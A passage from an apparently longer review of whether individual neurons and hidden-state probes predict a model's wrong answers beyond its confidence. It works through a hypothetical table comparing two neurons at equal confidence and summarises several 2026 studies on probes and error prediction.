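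The signal depended on how developers had trained the model. In two models trained only to imitate worked solutions, CLUE barely matched majority voting or did worse. It was also weak on broader questions on subjects such as law and finance, where it labelled 60.4% of Nemotron's answers correctly. The test seems to have contained 1,263 correct answers and 2,737 wrong ones, so labelling every answer as wrong would have scored 68%.

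### Comparing answers of equal confidence

Whether a neuron is a useful addition to a confidence score depends on whether it still predicts errors among answers of equal confidence. A neuron with a lower AUROC than the score can still detect errors that confidence misses, while one that beats a crude confidence measure may add nothing to a better one.

Suppose a model gives 800 answers with confidence near 0.9 and 200 with confidence near 0.6, and 80 answers in each group are wrong. The table shows how many answers are wrong when each of two neurons is active and when it is inactive.

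| | Neuron active | Neuron inactive |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron A, confidence near 0.9 | 8 of 80 (10%) | 72 of 720 (10%) |
| Neuron A, confidence near 0.6 | 64 of 160 (40%) | 16 of 40 (40%) |
| Neuron B, confidence near 0.9 | 48 of 180 (27%) | 32 of 620 (5%) |
| Neuron B, confidence near 0.6 | 24 of 60 (40%) | 56 of 140 (40%) |
| Either neuron, all answers | 72 of 240 (30%) | 88 of 760 (12%) |

Over all 1,000 answers, both neurons catch 45% of errors and falsely flag 20% of correct answers, but only neuron B gives a user information beyond the network's confidence. Neuron A is just more active when confidence is low, and within each confidence group its activity is unrelated to whether the answer is correct. Neuron B flags 180 confident answers that are wrong five times as often as the other confident answers.

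The test can mislead if the confidence values are imprecise. Jaeger and colleagues found that standard 32-bit arithmetic rounded many high softmax probabilities, so predictions with different confidences became tied. In one CIFAR-10 classifier, this lowered the AUROC of confidence from 0.949 to 0.859. A neuron that tracked the lost differences would seem to predict errors among answers of equal confidence, even though more precise confidence values would predict the same errors.

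Matching on confidence leaves few errors in each group, so it may be more practical to use the other test described earlier, which compares error predictors with and without the new signal. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) uses this design for a score based on saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that most influenced a prediction. The researchers fitted both predictors on 3,080 patients, then tested them on 3,081 others and at outside hospitals. The same design would work with a neuron's activity as the signal, and would also show whether any benefit survives distribution shift.

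Shin and Kim's combined detectors provide such a test for image classifiers. The closest equivalent for language models is *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), which studies models that pass their activations through the same layers repeatedly. It tests whether hidden states add to two simpler signals of a wrong answer, the answer's length and the model's confidence in its tokens. Early in the reasoning, hidden states added little when comparing answers to different questions, once the baseline also included each question's difficulty. They could still help distinguish between two answers to the same question.

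Other studies only compare the two signals side by side. In *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026), a probe on the hidden states of a code-writing model had an AUROC of 0.842, compared with 0.838 for a confidence measure based on entropy. In a second model, the probe scored 0.677 and confidence 0.703. These results suggest that the probe would add little to confidence, though it could still help because two detectors with similar AUROCs can catch different errors.

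Features of the question are also competing predictors of correctness, as Seo and colleagues' experiments suggested. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that hidden states improved the prediction of correct answers by at most about 3 percentage points over features of the prompt, which was within the noise. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) adds the length and form of the answer to these competing predictors.

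None of the studies described here reports an equal-confidence test for a single neuron or for H-neurons. Anyone repeating Gao and colleagues' search could add one with little extra work.
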